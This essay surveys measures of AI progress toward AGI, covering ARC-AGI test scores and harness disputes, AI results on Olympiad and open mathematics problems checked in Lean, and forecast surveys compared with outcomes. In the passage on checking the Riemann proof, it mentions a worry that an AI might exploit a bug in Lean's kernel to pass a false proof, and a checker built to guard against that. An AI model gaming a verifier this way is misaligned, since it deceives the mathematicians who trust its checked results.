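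OpenAI's o3 then did much better. It was an early reasoning model, which worked through a problem in a long private text before answering. In December 2024 it scored 75.7 percent. With 172 times as much computing, which cost at least thousands of dollars per puzzle, it scored 87.5 percent. Most of the puzzles take a person about 30 seconds. The o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 used far less computing and scored 41 percent at its low setting and 53 percent at medium, according to test results quoted in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

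The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the original test was the only one at the time to pinpoint the shift to reasoning models. Language models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on it in March 2026. ARC Prize has an interest in saying so, but the point is a good one, because a test on which models improve steadily as they get bigger can't show that a new kind of model does something the old kind couldn't.

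### ARC-AGI-2 and practice puzzles

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the original test, but a puzzle may combine several rules or use a symbol whose meaning determines which rule applies. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure each was solvable. People take about five minutes per puzzle. The two o3 settings that had scored 41 and 53 percent on the original test each scored 3 percent or less on ARC-AGI-2.

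ARC Prize reported that by December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 per puzzle. A system that used Gemini 3 Pro to repeatedly refine its answers reached 54 percent at about $30 per puzzle. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5 percent by July 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent in November.

Much cheaper systems scored nearly as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. It was built on a free model and ran offline on four graphics cards for twelve hours. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another step inspected and revised their answers.

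ARC Prize thinks that companies' scores by then came partly from training on similar puzzles. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* explains how this can happen even if nobody sees the private puzzles. A model invents puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model may have practised almost everything in the private puzzles. In an interview quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet called this "preemptive brute forcing".

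His foundation's evidence comes from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Given a puzzle as a table of numbers, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colour code, but the instructions mentioned neither the code nor the test, so the model had evidently trained on ARC-AGI material. Many of the puzzles are public and meant for practice, which means that training on them isn't cheating. The evidence doesn't show how much this training raised the score.

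A very small model provides better evidence that the puzzles don't require general intelligence. The model, trained from scratch, had 76 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Opus 4.5, a very different model, had scored about the same a year earlier.

### Games without rules

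ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player is not told what the keys do, what the rules are or what the goal is. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover this, and what counts as finishing a level, from how the grid changes after each move.

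The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter, and they contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures such as keys. ARC Prize also tried to keep them different from existing video games and from each other. It treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate programs. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models, and the other half are for ARC Prize's competition.

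ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that ten members of the public tried each game and at least two of them finished it. This doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two employees used the official records to estimate that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

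### Counting actions

A model gets more credit for finishing a level in fewer actions, because a patient program could finish some levels by trying everything. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took and uses the one in the middle as the human baseline. If that person needed h actions and the model needs a, then

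score for the level = (h / a)²

A model that beats the baseline gets a small bonus. One that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 percent. Later levels count for more because players have to combine what they learned earlier. In a game with five levels, level 1 is worth 1/15 of the total and level 5 is worth 5/15.

A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7 percent. When the test came out, the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. So it couldn't reliably finish even the first levels, which teach players the basics.

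Six months later, GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than people in the more favourable of two set-ups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. The best models tended to play about as efficiently as people once they had worked out a game's rules. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

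The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so if anything it favours the human side. But counting actions leaves out computing and experience before the test, which both matter for Chollet's definition. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered all 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula divides by all the relevant practice a system has had, but the action count covers only practice inside the game, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other games Astra trained on. ARC Prize sensibly tries to keep the private games unfamiliar, but it can't measure how unfamiliar they are to a particular model.

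### Two harnesses

ARC Prize at first refused to use a harness, meaning special software around the model. Every model received the same short instructions, to the effect that it was playing a game and should try to win. A harness built at Duke University had raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent in one game, but in another the model scored 0 with and without it. The researchers concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses mostly reflect how well the designers understand particular games.

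In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the plain set-up wasn't neutral either. Its models do most of their thinking in private text, which the official harness deleted after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when the record gets too long. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

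ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it. The scores are very different:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
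| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score on the Standard harness, at around 80 percent.

There is a good case for counting preserved reasoning as part of the model. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a person who forgot it after every move would play badly too. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. The two settings also contain no information about the games. Chollet accepted much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but considers general settings fair if any customer can use them and testers report the settings and cost.

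However, the Standard harness gives a model everything it needs to solve each game. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it by deciding for itself what to write down. Astra's notes show that this is possible. In one game, it recorded the turn number, its coordinates, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. A model that understands a game but can't leave itself adequate notes has a real weakness. Testers also can't see the preserved reasoning, so they can't check what information the model carries from one move to the next.

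The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes further and treats the 99.9 percent as the score of an assembled system. Its best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when testers set its reasoning effort to none, compared with 62.7 percent with maximum effort and the Standard harness. With no reasoning effort there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so most of that gain probably came from a fuller record of the game. That record contains what has happened so far, but no advice or explanation of the rules.

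That makes it different from a harness like Schema. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. This raised two Claude models' scores to about 99 percent on the public games, with a stronger model taking over any game that scored below 80. In Schema, people supplied a method for learning the games, which is part of what the test is supposed to measure.

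The adapter's score seems a fairer measure of whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people, because the adapter lets the machine remember as people do. The Standard score is better for comparing companies. Many reports, including The Next Web's by its own admission, mistakenly mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the Standard set-up. On the Standard set-up alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months, which is already a large gain.

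### What ARC Prize says a high score proves

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In September 2026, Astra's result led some people to declare that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It pointed out that the games are small and closed. Unlike most of the real world, they have rules that never change, actions that always have the same effect in the same situation, and levels with a definite end.

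Claims for the test have become more modest over time. In 2019 Chollet offered it as a measure of human-like general intelligence, and in 2024 ARC Prize called it the only such measure. In January 2025, just after o3's success, ARC Prize (2025) said the test's purpose was to draw attention to things that are easy for people and hard for AI, until no such gap remains. A talk from that year, summarised in *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), presents the test as a compass for research and says that a high score doesn't show that a system is AGI.

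ARC Prize now treats success on its tests as necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. The change came after o3, so it looks like a retreat. But ARC Prize can't have made it to explain away the results of 2026, because in early 2025 the best models were still failing ARC-AGI-2 almost completely.

### Replacing a solved test

The paper *ARC-AGI-3* says that the gap between AI and people is by definition a moving target, so the test has to change as AI improves. Critics could answer that if the makers replace the test every time a machine beats it, success can never count in a machine's favour. In 2026, someone in the forum thread that quotes Chollet predicted that models would start to score high on ARC-AGI-3, and that Chollet would say the companies had gamed it and then release ARC-AGI-4.

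The prediction was about half right. ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027, but it didn't dismiss Astra's result as gaming the test. It had said in advance that beating ARC-AGI-3 meant matching human efficiency on games the system had never seen. It agreed that Astra had done this, and it didn't change the standard after the result.

Chollet's theory also gives a reason to keep writing new tests. If developers can prepare a system to do well at any known kind of task, every fixed test will eventually measure preparation. Exam boards write new papers every year for much the same reason, but they keep the same syllabus, while ARC Prize changed the skills it tested. ARC-AGI-3 added exploring and finding a goal, so the near-zero scores at its launch couldn't show whether the high scores on the earlier puzzles had been genuine. New puzzles of the same kind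 and difficulty as the earlier ones, made without reference to the public set, would have been a better check. *PotARCin* (2026) takes a similar approach with the original puzzles, testing whether a model that has inferred a rule can reuse it in closely related cases.

The earlier versions of ARC-AGI were persuasive because ordinary people could do what the best models couldn't. ARC-AGI-4 may be harder to defend on these grounds because, according to Faisal, it is meant to test the creation of genuinely new ideas. If ten ordinary people can't do the new tasks either, a model's failure won't show that it lacks an ability people generally have.

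## Competition mathematics and open problems

Proving theorems has been a marker task since the beginnings of AI, although most people can't do it. In 1957, Simon forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A proof can run to hundreds of pages, and one false step can make it worthless. Search alone is less effective than in chess, because a mathematician can use any known theorem or invent a new definition at each step.

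Proofs are also easier to mark than answers about novels, because a computer can check every step.

### Formal proofs and Lean

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking takes so many steps that people leave it to computers.

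An informal proof that the sum of two even numbers is always even takes one line: if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n). A formal proof also has to define "even" and justify taking out the factor of 2.

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). It is a programming language with a large shared library of verified mathematics called Mathlib. A person or a model writes a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects it. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the code or how convincing it looks, which is useful because language models can write fluent arguments that contain mistakes.

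### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. The top half of contestants get medals, and about 8 percent get gold. In *IMO Grand Challenge* (2019), Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, announced the goal of building an AI that could win gold. To avoid arguments about marking, the AI would receive the problems in Lean and answer with proofs that Lean could check.

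In early 2022, two AI researchers recorded how likely they thought it was that an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, expected AI to progress fairly gradually. He first put the chance below 4 percent, then raised it to 8 percent after looking at real problems and medal cutoffs, as he explained in comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could be catastrophic, expected more sudden jumps and put the chance above 16 percent. At the time, a theorem prover from OpenAI had solved two Olympiad problems, and the company described it as still very far from the best students.

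Christiano agreed that if AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit. This follows from their forecasts, because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If AI had failed, Christiano would have earned only log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, since both had thought failure more likely.

Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. That doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so by Bayes' rule he thought gold was about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he put the chance that AI would solve a contest's hardest problem at 4 percent.

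In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems reached silver-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems by solving four of the six. According to Nature Asia, one of them, AlphaProof, had learned by attempting proofs in Lean and finding out which ones worked. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), as Project Halo's teams had done with chemistry questions. Some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

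A year later, several models solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the result for a version of Google's Gemini, which read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* reported the same level for a system with computer-checked proofs. This was closer to the 2019 challenge, although de Moura had also asked for the AI to be open source.

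Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had called gold likely, so both were too pessimistic about this task. But Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, and as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out, solving them didn't necessarily mean that AI could do research. Live Science quoted Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying that none of these systems had ever produced anything interesting that mathematicians didn't already know.

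### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in November 2024, is closer to research mathematics. Mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems for it, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them unpublished. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, that is hard to guess and that a program can check. At first, the best models solved fewer than 2 percent. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier, a small set of problems that can take specialists weeks to solve.

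OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them, though Epoch AI held some back for testing. FrontierMath also marks only the final answer, so a model could get credit for a right answer with a faulty argument. In NoCha, the test on whole novels, readers found that some right answers came with faulty explanations.

An open problem has no known answer that could have leaked into an AI system's training data. If the system must give its solution as a formal proof, a computer can check the whole argument.

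### From Erdős problems to 372 results at once

AI's first successes with open problems came largely from a list of questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps the list online and has worked out the most sensible version of each ambiguous question. From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved", according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Some had been solved years earlier without anyone updating their status, so a problem listed as "open" may already have a published solution.

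In the first round of First Proof, a test with questions from mathematicians' own research, AI models together solved about eight problems but also wrote thousands of pages of "garbage", as the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*).

In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result so far, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In July, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, and Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that it was "a big day".

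On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63 percent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6 percent of those it attempted. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Nearly all came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

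One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which researchers had worked on for their whole careers. The proof means that for many optimisation problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than a standard method's is as hard as solving any NP-complete problem.

Later in October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the logic problem 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether any setting satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but under the hypothesis every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. The new method takes 2^(o(n)) steps, so for any δ above zero, however small, it takes fewer than 2^(δn) steps once n is large enough.

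The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that one of its models found the main algorithm without human input ten days before OpenAI's release. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they have lost that support. Whether P equals NP remains open, because 2^(o(n)) can still grow faster than any fixed power of n.

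### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis says that every value of s at which the function is zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

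These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A simple formula predicts roughly how many primes there are below x. If no zero has a real part above θ, the prediction is off by at most about x^θ. One of OpenAI's October papers had proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. For x = 10¹⁶, that limits the error to around 10¹⁴, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to around 10⁸, a million times smaller.

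Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Nobody was going to read it, so mathematicians had to decide which checks would be enough. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four:

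- Experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and found it correct.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement and not a similar one.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last check matters because Lean's kernel could contain a mistake. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs that year, and some people worried that an AI would exploit one instead of writing a real proof, a possibility people had joked about in 2019. Breitner hadn't seen any AI do this without being asked, but he wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and it accepted the Riemann proof. The communities concluded that they were fully confident in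 the result.

Alpöge guided the work, so the proof doesn't show what Claude can do alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

### Counting the solved problems

A few spectacular results could misrepresent the whole field, so a systematic count is useful. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and recorded when each was resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record was four in a year, so problems were resolved at 16 times the record rate.

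djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. This matters because a counterexample to a general claim is a single object, and a program may find one by trying an enormous number of candidates, much as Deep Blue tried moves. If most of the AI results were of this kind, a fairly narrow method might explain them. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21 percent) were counterexamples.

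Ranking problems by mentions prevents anyone from picking only the ones that AI solved, but it favours conjectures with a name and an exact statement, which are easy to search for in papers. A vaguer goal, such as finding the right theory for a new kind of object, is unlikely to appear on the list. The count also includes results by people who relied heavily on AI, and companies probably aimed at the famous problems first. These factors don't come close to explaining a sixteenfold increase, but the figure measures progress on precisely stated questions rather than on mathematics as a whole.

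### Translating published proofs

Another task on Marcus and Davis's 2022 list was to convert any proof in the mathematical literature from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. This tests reading as well as mathematics, because a model has to work out what the author meant and fill in every step the author left out.

In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof from the 1990s draws on several deep theories, and Buzzard had been leading his own effort to formalise a more modern version. *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, congratulates Anthropic and notes that the theorem was the last entry on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise.

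Ordinary papers may be a better test of the criterion than famous theorems. Taylor uses Lean for his own research and has published instructions for verifying a paper, which he says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. Buzzard wrote in his introduction to Taylor's post that he wouldn't have believed this in 2024.

The criterion covers "arbitrary" proofs, though, whereas an author who formalises his own paper can explain what he meant. OpenAI's October release shows what can go wrong without such help. About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). But in about 38 of 290 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper proves Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.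 Buzzard had the impression that OpenAI published before all the translations were finished, and the company never said they were complete.

Models can therefore translate very hard proofs, and probably most proofs when someone who knows the subject checks the definitions. To settle whether they meet the criterion as written, someone could draw papers at random from good journals, have a model translate them without the authors' help, and report how many main theorems it translated correctly. Some published proofs contain mistakes, so a fair test would also give the model credit for finding one.

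A translation of mathematics into formal language can be correct but of little use. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large effort to formalise the subject but think a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. Mathlib is useful because other people can build on its definitions, but Lean's kernel doesn't check whether a definition is good.

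### Proofs without understanding

The October release shocked mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said he had thought of the partial Riemann result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that he would never have connected.

Few of the mathematicians who commented on the results doubted that they were impressive, but they disagreed about what had been lost. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, had argued in April that mathematicians produce understanding and that theorems are only part of it. On this view, people come to understand a subject by spending hours on examples and failed attempts. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes how anyone can now skip those hours by pasting an open problem into a model and waiting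 an hour or two. Litt, who is more cheerful, imagined a library containing every proof and thought mathematicians would be thrilled and start reading, because their job is to try to understand things.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wants to keep human understanding central but rejects the idea that companies should leave open problems alone, arguing that anyone is free to solve them.

Universities and conferences used to be able to treat a proof as good evidence that its author understood something. Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, thinks that someone who isn't a high-level mathematician can now produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in a few weeks. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because, according to the programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has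 made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they can submit at most five papers, the submissions are public, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. The conference's list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

STOC's video serves the same purpose as Turing's oral exam, but for people instead of machines. It is a weaker test because the author can rehearse it and nobody can ask follow-up questions.

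### Ability outside mathematics

Some people expected success at mathematics to settle the question of general intelligence. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* suggested that once AI could beat people at mathematics, little fundamental would remain to be done. After the Riemann proof, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether superintelligence had begun.

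Copying can't explain these results, and neither can a narrow skill like a chess program's, because the models work across most areas of mathematics. They can also keep a very long argument consistent, which should help with any work that needs careful reasoning.

Mathematics has the same advantages as easily checked software because the program Lean can check proofs of any length, both while a model is being trained and while it works. A doctor choosing a treatment or a government planning a tax has no such program and may wait years to find out whether the decision was right.

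More than half of the October papers had no Lean code, so the model could evidently get a lot right without a formal check. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which isn't unusual for new mathematics. But hardly anyone had read the rest by then, so the small number of withdrawals is weak evidence of how many mistakes remain.

The best evidence about harder-to-check work comes from the papers, because a good paper has to explain its proof as well as be right. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's paper on it almost impossible to read without AI help. In messages that Aaronson published, she complained that it cited irrelevant work and used earlier results without saying why they applied. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026)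 reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Some of this may be because the proofs are so strange that nobody could explain them well yet. But Moshkovitz complains about ordinary faults that a good supervisor would catch in a student's draft. The models that wrote these papers could prove theorems that everyone else had failed to prove, but they were worse than many graduate students at explaining why the proofs work.

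## Lists of tasks, dated forecasts and the claim that AGI has arrived

A program that could do nothing else mastered chess, and language models passed the Turing test partly by using slang. Researchers can often find a narrow way to do one task, but finding one that works for ten tasks with little in common is much harder, so people looking for a better sign of AGI have put together lists. As early as 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Recent lists often include dates, so anyone can check later who was right.

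Bayes' rule shows what a list adds. Suppose a generally intelligent system would succeed at any given task with probability 0.9, and a system without general intelligence with probability 0.5. One success multiplies the odds of general intelligence by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Eight independent successes multiply them by

1.8⁸ ≈ 110

Real successes aren't independent, because the tasks may share a shortcut. For example, if a program can check the results of all eight tasks, a system that is good only at easily checked work might do them all. The calculation also assumes that one system did everything on the list.

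### When researchers expected each task

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the largest surveys of when AI will be able to do particular tasks. In 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and about a fifth, 352 people, replied. The survey covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel, and each person made forecasts for only a few. Some estimated the year by which a task would have a 50 percent chance of being feasible. Others estimated the probability that a task would be feasible by fixed dates, such as ten years away. A 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and covered 39 tasks.

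In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers answered a further survey, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. These are some of the median forecasts from 2016 and 2024:

| Task | Survey | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | about 2022 | Robots missed the date |
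| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2016 | about 2024 | Leading models passed 90 percent on HumanEval in 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a good grade | 2016 | about 2026 | Chatbots could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | about 2050 | AI systems got full marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, a similar contest |
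| Prove theorems good enough for top journals | 2016 | about 2059 | Largely achieved in 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2024 | about 2054 | Achieved in 2026 |

The researchers were about right on simple code, too optimistic about laundry and decades too pessimistic about mathematics. Moravec's paradox would lead you to expect the mistake about laundry. Whether AI has completed the theorem task is somewhat debatable, because the survey's wording included coming up with the theorems, and people had posed most of the problems that AI solved in 2026.

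The answers also depended heavily on the wording. In 2023, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50 percent chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. These dates should be close together, since an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey only a year before, which suggests that the researchers didn't hold firm views.

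### Forecasts scored against results

Todd compared various groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months, and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at forecasting world events, were the least accurate. AI experts came somewhat closer. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

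Todd also scored his forecasts from August 2025. He expected the best score on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, to be 32 percent at the end of 2026. It was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, he expected 23 percent by the end of 2026, but models reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Most of the other forecasters had expected even less.

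Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. But superforecasters underestimated sales. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual sales by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Progress toward AGI over the past two years therefore looks greater when measured by test scores than by changes in the economy.

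In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor scored a different set of forecasts and found that most had overestimated AI. Her sample consisted of predictions people had volunteered in public, and people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to volunteer them. Todd's sample came largely from panels and surveys, where people answer the same questions whatever they expect.

Marking forecasts true or false can also hide how close they were. One person in Jessica Taylor's collection gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The prediction failed, but AI solved one of the problems in September 2026, nine months after the deadline. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey was off by 28 years.

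Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored a set of practical tasks. In January 2026 its author had chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80 percent chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance for each harder one. The expected number of successes was therefore

5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5

By 13 August, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple choose-your-own-adventure game as good as the worst ones on sale. The author counted writing a publishable mathematics paper as done "in spirit", because AI had proved the theorems but might not be able to explain them well enough. Nobody had documented an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was far from being able to organise a wedding with 100 guests.

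At a steady pace, AI would have achieved about three of the five successes by mid-August. It achieved four, which is about 30 percent faster than expected. The author's estimate was 30 to 50 percent. There are so few tasks that leaving out the mathematics paper would put AI exactly on schedule. The author also notes that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too. Organizing a wedding is harder to specify because the couple may change their minds and the caterer may not reply.

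### Marcus's two bets

In 2022, Elon Musk said AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that it wouldn't. Musk would have won if AI could do at least three of five tasks: follow a film, follow a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translate published proofs into a form a computer can check. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer, and others raised the total to $500,000. Musk hadn't answered by the time Wadhwa and Marcus wrote about it.

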